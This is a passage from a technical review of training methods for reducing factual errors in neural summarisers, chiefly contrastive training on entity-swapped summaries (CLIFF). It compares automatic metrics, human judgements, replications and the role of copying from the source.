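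ROUGE doesn't directly measure consistency, fluency or content. Shuffling the words of a reference summary would make it unreadable but leave its ROUGE-1 score perfect. A good summary can also score badly if its wording differs from the reference. ROUGE is especially hard to interpret on XSum, where the reference summaries contain details that the articles don't support. A model that stops inventing details will also match fewer of these, so a small drop in ROUGE may even be a good sign.

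### CLIFF's automatic scores

The table gives Cao and Wang's results for entity swaps. Higher is better for every score.

| Model | Training | XSum QuestEval | XSum FactCC | XSum ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail FactCC | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Ordinary | 33.09 | 23.92 | 37.14 | 50.94 | 49.07 | 40.82 |
| BART | Contrastive, swaps | 33.30 | 25.67 | 35.60 | 51.05 | 50.96 | 40.89 |
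| BART | Unlikelihood, swaps | 32.90 | 23.94 | 34.96 | 49.77 | 32.37 | 40.18 |
| PEGASUS | Ordinary | 32.50 | 25.48 | 39.07 | 50.21 | 44.44 | 40.39 |
| PEGASUS | Contrastive, swaps | 33.09 | 25.09 | 38.58 | 51.16 | 52.97 | 38.95 |
| PEGASUS | Unlikelihood, swaps | 32.88 | 24.76 | 37.91 | 50.43 | 43.02 | 38.96 |

Contrastive training on swaps raised QuestEval scores for both BART and PEGASUS on XSum and CNN/DailyMail, but by less than one point each time. Under Cao and Wang's strict significance test, both QuestEval gains were significant for PEGASUS and neither was for BART, though BART's FactCC gain on XSum was significant. PEGASUS's FactCC score rose by more than eight points on CNN/DailyMail and fell slightly on XSum.

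Cao and Wang describe the ROUGE scores of their contrastive models as comparable to or better than those of ordinarily trained models. This is fair for BART on CNN/DailyMail, but training with entity swaps lowered ROUGE-L by 1.5 points for BART on XSum and by 1.4 points for PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail.

Unlikelihood training on the same swaps did worse than contrastive training in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table and was ahead by 0.01 in the other. Across seven kinds of negative example and both datasets, contrastive training also scored higher on QuestEval in 12 of 14 comparisons with BART and 11 of 14 with PEGASUS.

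Cao and Wang also tried two methods that don't train the summariser on false summaries. The corrector that Cao and colleagues had trained on corrupted summaries left BART's scores almost unchanged. Fine-tuning BART only on XSum examples without detected errors lowered QuestEval to 32.25 and ROUGE-L to 30.35.

### What the judges preferred

Three judges compared summaries from four methods with those of an ordinarily trained BART, using 100 articles from each dataset. The contrastive models had trained on SysLowCon's negatives (the summariser's own low-confidence outputs) or on summaries of other articles. None of the four methods used entity swaps, so CLIFF's human results don't test them. The table gives the percentage of judgements in which each method's summary was better than BART's, then the percentage in which it was worse. The rest were ties.

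| Method | XSum, consistency | XSum, informativeness | CNN/DailyMail, consistency | CNN/DailyMail, informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, SysLowCon | 31.3, 7.0 | 8.7, 13.0 | 20.0, 2.3 | 15.7, 8.7 |
| Contrastive, other articles | 21.7, 10.3 | 5.3, 14.7 | 20.7, 2.3 | 17.3, 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood, MaskEnt | 26.3, 11.7 | 6.3, 13.0 | 17.3, 3.0 | 18.0, 11.0 |
| Reranking by FactCC | 23.7, 4.7 | 3.3, 12.3 | 4.7, 0.7 | 2.3, 11.3 |

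SysLowCon clearly improved consistency on both datasets. On XSum, its summaries were rated less informative than ordinary BART's more often than they were rated more informative, although Cao and Wang report the reverse. The percentages correspond to about 26 wins and 39 losses in 300 judgements, a gap small enough to be due to chance. SysLowCon still had more wins for informativeness than the other three methods. On CNN/DailyMail, all three methods that train on false summaries improved informativeness.

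The judges agreed much more about consistency than about informativeness. Their agreement on consistency was 0.62 for XSum and 0.89 for CNN/DailyMail, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on informativeness was 0.33 for XSum and 0.34 for CNN/DailyMail.

The way the summaries were presented probably favoured the new methods. Judges saw the ordinary summary first, with its errors highlighted, and then the four new summaries in random order without highlighting, so they had to find any errors in the new ones themselves. This may have inflated the new methods' wins for consistency, though it doesn't explain why some of them won more often than others.

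Under the instructions, a model could also do better on consistency by leaving out doubtful details, with no penalty for informativeness. In one example, the article says a fundraising appeal had hoped to raise £2,000, but the ordinary summary gives the target as £10,000. A new summary that omits the target counts as equally informative, because false content earns no credit. It counts as more informative only if it gives the correct figure.

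Cao and Wang had the judges record how each method removed BART's errors, to find out how much of the improvement came from deletion. The contrastive models replaced wrong names and numbers with correct ones more often than unlikelihood training or reranking did, so at least some of the improvement came from adding correct information.

### How far to trust the automatic measures

Cao and Wang also compared the automatic scores with the errors that annotators marked in 300 summaries from each dataset. The table gives the correlation between each score and the percentage of a summary's tokens that were part of an error. A reliable measure of consistency would have a correlation close to −1.

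| Measure | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| FactCC | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.13 | −0.06 |

QuestEval was the best of the three, but its correlation of −0.43 means it accounts for only about 18% of the variation in error rates between XSum summaries. FactCC was almost unrelated to the error rate on XSum and did worse there than ROUGE-L. The rise in BART's FactCC score on XSum, from 23.92 to 25.67, is therefore very weak evidence that swaps made its summaries more accurate.

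Averages over thousands of summaries can be informative even when individual scores are noisy, as long as the noise doesn't favour one method. The human comparison on XSum is a rough check on this. In the next table, the judges' column shows the percentage of wins on consistency minus the percentage of losses, and the other columns show changes from ordinary BART.

| Method | Judges | QuestEval | FactCC |
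|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, SysLowCon | +24.3 | +0.26 | +1.55 |
| Reranking by FactCC | +19.0 | −0.14 | +14.53 |
| Unlikelihood, MaskEnt | +14.6 | +0.12 | +0.30 |
| Contrastive, other articles | +11.4 | +0.09 | +0.96 |

Reranking by FactCC was bound to raise the FactCC score. Cao and Wang report that it sometimes chose summaries with peculiar words that FactCC scored highly, "without improving factuality". At least on XSum, though, their judges preferred the reranked summaries five times as often as they rejected them. FactCC greatly overstated the benefit of reranking, while QuestEval showed none. QuestEval ranked the other three methods in the same order as the judges did.

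On CNN/DailyMail, the judges saw little difference, and nearly 95% of their verdicts on reranking were ties. Reranking PEGASUS's summaries on this dataset raised the FactCC score from 44.44 to 61.04 and slightly lowered the QuestEval score.

A measure can also confuse inconsistency with omission. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trained a model to produce representations of texts that are sensitive to facts but not to style. The researchers measured the similarity between its representations of articles and their summaries, then compared the results with experts' ratings of the consistency of 1,600 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The correlation was 0.21 before the training and 0.02 after it. The training had probably taught the model to treat two texts as similar only if nearly all the facts in one appeared in the other, so it gave accurate summaries low scores for being short.

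### Repeating CLIFF and comparing it with simpler methods

Song and colleagues retrained CLIFF with three random seeds for each model and dataset. On XSum, it raised QuestEval by 0.38 points for BART and 0.33 for PEGASUS. These gains are small but seem real, since they are several times the variation between seeds. On CNN/DailyMail, the gains were only 0.08 and 0.01, and the gain of almost one point that Cao and Wang had found for PEGASUS did not reappear.

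Results on other measures are less favourable. When Zeng and colleagues compared models using FEQA, CLIFF scored below ordinary BART on XSum but above it on CNN/DailyMail.

Song and colleagues also compared CLIFF with two alternatives that don't need false summaries. One is filtering, which removes training examples whose reference summaries contain names that the article lacks. The other keeps ordinary training but changes how the trained model chooses its words. The table gives the results for PEGASUS. A higher abstractiveness score means that a summary copies less from its source.

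| Method | XSum QuestEval | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum abstractiveness | CNN/DailyMail QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.94 | 36.36 | 79.60 | 51.44 | 37.08 | 11.44 |
| CLIFF | 33.27 | 35.86 | 78.51 | 51.45 | 37.06 | 11.23 |
| Filtering | 33.49 | 34.89 | 78.08 | 51.86 | 36.69 | 9.67 |
| Different word choice | 34.11 | 35.29 | 77.39 | 52.60 | 37.52 | 13.61 |

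CLIFF had the smallest QuestEval gain of the three methods on both datasets. Filtering's lead over CLIFF on XSum is within its own variation between seeds, but the lead from choosing words differently is not. Choosing words differently also improved all three scores on CNN/DailyMail. CLIFF's ROUGE-L on XSum was the closest to ordinary training's.

Even switching between standard ways of choosing words can change a model's consistency score by far more than CLIFF's gains. Ye and colleagues measured an ordinary BART's AlignScore on XSum at 61.9 with beam search, 58.9 when it always took the most likely token and 19.2 when it sampled at random. Comparing two training methods therefore means little unless both models choose words in the same way.

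Song and colleagues also tested whether CLIFF makes a model rely more on the article when the article contradicts what the model learned earlier. They changed a name in each article and made the same change in its summary. For BART on XSum, the new name was less probable than the original by an average of 0.752 after ordinary training and 0.742 after CLIFF. Adding altered articles to CLIFF's training reduced the gap to 0.113.

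One test article was about a Canadian woman arrested in Turkey for insulting the president. Song and colleagues changed "Turkey" to "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland, but the CLIFF model's summary still said the arrest was in Turkey. This example is harder than most real conflicts between an article and what a model learned in training, because the altered article still named President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, and most readers would also have inferred Turkey. On average, though, CLIFF's small gain in consistency on ordinary articles also did not make the model much more likely to follow a surprising one.

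### Later studies with human judges

Three other studies asked people to check the results. Each mixed swaps with other kinds of false summary, so none isolates the effect of swaps.

Liu, Sun and Gao's study of customer feedback comes closest to testing swaps. They combined same-type swaps with reversed descriptions, such as "Eggs have good smells" for "Eggs have bad smells", and trained the summariser to keep a margin between the true and false versions. Annotators judged whether the summaries were consistent, covering 124 messages for BART and 600 for a second model, T5.

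| Result | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of inconsistent summaries | 44.1% | 31.6% |
| Wrong-product errors corrected | 63.6% | 46.7% |
| Wrong descriptions corrected | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| Consistent summaries that became inconsistent | 1.2% | 2.1% |

These improvements are much larger than CLIFF's automatic scores would suggest. The task suits the method unusually well, because about 70% of the inconsistent summaries the researchers had examined beforehand were of the two kinds they then imitated, and experts wrote the references for the purpose. BART's percentages are based on few errors, though, because the sample was small. ROUGE-L rose by 0.68 points for BART and 0.43 for T5, which suggests that the summaries did not lose much content.

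*CONFIT* tested its five kinds of negative example on messenger conversations from SAMSum. Annotators rated summaries of 100 conversations for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 10 and marked the types of error. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary training, then for *CONFIT*.

| Model | Faithfulness | Missing information | Wrong person | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 5.54, 7.25 | 55%, 44% | 37%, 17% | 10%, 6% |
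| PEGASUS | 6.26, 6.77 | 56%, 50% | 25%, 18% | 4%, 7% |
| T5 | 5.42, 6.92 | 63%, 48% | 46%, 13% | 2%, 7% |

All three models became more faithful and left out less, and their ROUGE-L scores rose by 0.6 to 4.8 points. The paper claims a reduction in every kind of factual error, but PEGASUS and T5 got objects wrong more often, even though noun swaps were meant to reduce these errors. The increases in object errors are small enough to be due to chance.

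*CONFIT* also trains the model to recognise whether two words in a conversation come from the same speaker. The paper suggests that this explains the large fall in wrong-person errors, so the false summaries may not account for most of the improvement. The seven annotators were volunteers, including several of the paper's authors, and did not know which model had written which summary.

On 20 longer business meetings, the annotators again rated all three *CONFIT* models as more faithful, by 0.6 to 0.8 points. BARTScore, an automatic measure based on the probability BART assigns to a text, fell for all three. The paper attributes the drop to weaknesses in the measure, which is plausible, but 20 meetings are too few to settle the question.

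Adams and colleagues provide the best evidence from specialists. Trained chemists marked the errors in abstracts that three versions of the summariser PRIMERA had written for 25 chemistry papers. They also ranked each paper's three abstracts by relevance, with 1 as the best.

| Version | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | Total errors | Average relevance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.24 | 2.04 |
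| Further training for faithfulness | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| Further training for relevance | 1.67 | 1.43 | 3.10 | 1.85 |

Contrastive training on swaps and filled-in gaps removed about 41% of the errors. The abstracts ranked slightly lower for relevance, but a difference of 0.08 between average ranks over 25 papers could easily be due to chance.

The loss of relevance in chemistry seems real, judging by the automatic scores. On chemistry documents, the version that the chemists judged gained 0.22 standard deviations in faithfulness and lost 0.23 in relevance. Averaged over all nine ways of selecting false summaries and all three kinds of document, faithfulness rose by 0.13 and relevance fell by 0.07. Adams and colleagues measure relevance by similarity to the reference, so part of the fall may again come from dropping details that only the reference contains.

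The researchers suggest training on sets of summaries in which the less relevant ones also contain more errors, so that the model learns to prefer relevance and faithfulness together. In a first trial, they ranked the model's own summaries by relevance and chose sets in which this ranking agreed as closely as possible with the faithfulness scores. Relevance and faithfulness both improved on all three datasets.

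### Later studies with automatic measures

Rajagopal and colleagues made T5 more accurate by training it on swapped summaries, but its ROUGE-L score fell by 0.9 to 1.5 points. They compared 100 pairs of XSum summaries by hand and found little difference in 68, more named entities in 23, and greater accuracy despite a lower ROUGE score in 9. For example, a vague summary said that the football club Darlington had appealed to the Football Association over a lack of seating. After the extra training, the model wrote that the club had launched an appeal to raise £150,000 for new seats.

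Here the training made summaries more specific, rather than teaching the model to avoid errors by omitting names. But the three groups add up to 100, so they include no summaries that got worse. The automatic score on XSum rose by less than two points, so the sample probably makes the method look better than it is.

*CO2Sum* directly tests swaps with a different training objective, a margin on the replaced words. On CNN/DailyMail, training with replaced named entities raised BART's QAGS score from 70.15 to 72.17. It also raised the share of simple statements (such as who did what) extracted from the summary that matched statements in the article, but QuestEval fell from 30.68 to 30.58. Two of the three measures favour swaps, though extracted statements are more likely to match when the summary copies the article's wording.

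*CO2Sum* also varied how much of each summary the program replaced, using words that a language model had picked. QAGS was higher than with ordinary training when the program replaced 15% of the words (73.22) or 30% (71.43), but slightly lower at 40% (69.79). On XSum, the best version raised QAGS by only 0.34 points.

Zhu and colleagues' study is useful because it separates the benefit of training on false summaries from the benefit of training on better true ones. The table averages their scores over BART, PEGASUS and Flan-T5. The coherence, fluency and relevance scores come from UniEval, and every score has a maximum of 1.

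| Dataset | Training | AlignScore | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | Human-written references | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| SAMSum | With GPT-3.5's true summaries | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| SAMSum | With its false summaries too | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| DialogSum | Human-written references | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
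| DialogSum | With GPT-3.5's true summaries | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| DialogSum | With its false summaries too | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

Here, the model trains on the false summaries through CLIFF's contrastive loss. GPT-3.5's true summaries account for about 73% of the total gain in AlignScore on SAMSum and 90% on DialogSum, calculated before rounding. If a study improved the true and false summaries at the same time, crediting the whole gain to the false ones would exaggerate their effect several times over.

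Fluency scores barely changed, but UniEval may be unable to detect small changes, though it would probably have detected a serious loss of fluency. The human-written references scored 0.93 and 0.92, almost the same as the summaries from every trained model, so there was little room for improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also tested FactPEGASUS, Wan and Bansal's system, which trains on entity swaps and repaired references. On the conversations in SAMSum, it scored 0.63 on AlignScore and 0.73 on relevance, compared with 0.81 and 0.84 for PEGASUS with ordinary training. A system designed for accurate news summaries can therefore do badly on conversations, but the swaps may not be the cause, because FactPEGASUS also has its own pretraining for news.

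### Copying more of the source

Copying from the source is the simplest way to stay accurate. *FEQA* found that errors become more frequent as models write more abstractive sentences. A rise in consistency may therefore mean only that the model has learned to copy more. If so, training it on more extractive summaries would work as well.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested how faithful a summariser becomes through copying alone. They divided the training data into four groups by the coverage of the reference summaries, which is the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the source. They then trained a separate BART model on each group, with no attempt to improve accuracy. Three annotators judged the summaries of 200 articles.

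The next table gives the results on Gigaword, the headline dataset. Loss truncation ignores training examples to which the model assigns very low probability. The other method, from Goyal and Durrett, ignores the words in references that a checker marks as unsupported.

| Training | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
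| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Ignoring unsupported words | 78.2% | 86.3% |

Both methods made BART more faithful, but they also made it copy more from the source. Linear interpolation between the two most extractive models gives the faithfulness expected from copying alone, which is 87.8% at loss truncation's coverage and 87.5% at the other method's. Neither method exceeded these figures, so neither did better than a model trained on suitably extractive references.

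Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from copying, but their Gigaword figures support a weaker claim. Going by the line that relates copying to faithfulness, the extra copying would add only about half a point of faithfulness, while the two methods gained three to four points. Ordinary training on all the data fell well below that line, and most of the methods' gain came from closing this gap. They don't seem to have closed it by copying more, although that would have worked equally well.

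Automatic measures make the problem worse. Across the models trained on Gigaword, scores from FactCC and two other checkers rose with coverage, so a model that copies more is likely to get a higher FactCC score.

Ladhak and colleagues did not test false summaries. The best evidence on CLIFF is Song and colleagues' abstractiveness score, which fell by about one point on XSum for both models and by half a point or less on CNN/DailyMail. CLIFF's models therefore copy slightly more than ordinary ones. We don't know whether the extra copying explains their small QuestEval gains, and testing this would require a set of control models on XSum. Rajagopal and colleagues believe that more copying contributed to their accuracy gains and to their lower ROUGE scores.

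Summaries can become more faithful without more copying. Ladhak and colleagues took one summary from each of their four control models and used a checker, fine-tuned on human judgements, to pick the least extractive one that it classified as faithful. On Gigaword, coverage fell to 64.6% while 84.2% of judgements were "faithful", slightly more than for ordinary training. Using the annotators' verdicts instead of the checker's raised this to 98.0% at similar coverage. The four summaries therefore usually included an accurate one in new words, but it was hard to identify.

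### Shorter summaries and missing details

In Zhu and colleagues' study, models trained on false summaries tended to write longer summaries than the references, which helps to explain why ROUGE fell so far. In one conversation, Hannah asks Amanda for Betty's number. The human-written summary has two short sentences, but BART, after contrastive training, retold the whole conversation and ended by reporting that Hannah "agrees and says goodbye". BART's summary had an AlignScore of 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the human one. Following the source turn by turn keeps a summary consistent but defeats much of the purpose of summarising.

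On news articles, contrastive training sometimes removed a wrong detail without replacing it. In one of Cao and Wang's examples, the supermarket company Tesco was disposing of its American chain, Fresh & Easy. Ordinary BART wrote that Tesco had agreed to sell the chain to a firm called Yucaipa "in a deal worth about 150m", but £150 million was what the disposal would cost Tesco. After contrastive training, BART gave no figure and kept all the correct details, including the names of the chain and the buyer.

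Leaving out correct details would be more harmful. QuestEval partly accounts for such omissions because it also reflects how much of the article a summary covers. CLIFF's higher scores on XSum are therefore unlikely to come from omission alone, although an average can hide lost details in individual summaries.

The judges also looked for details that were missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia. On XSum, all four methods they examined produced fewer of these details than ordinary BART. On CNN/DailyMail, the methods produced as many as ordinary BART or more.
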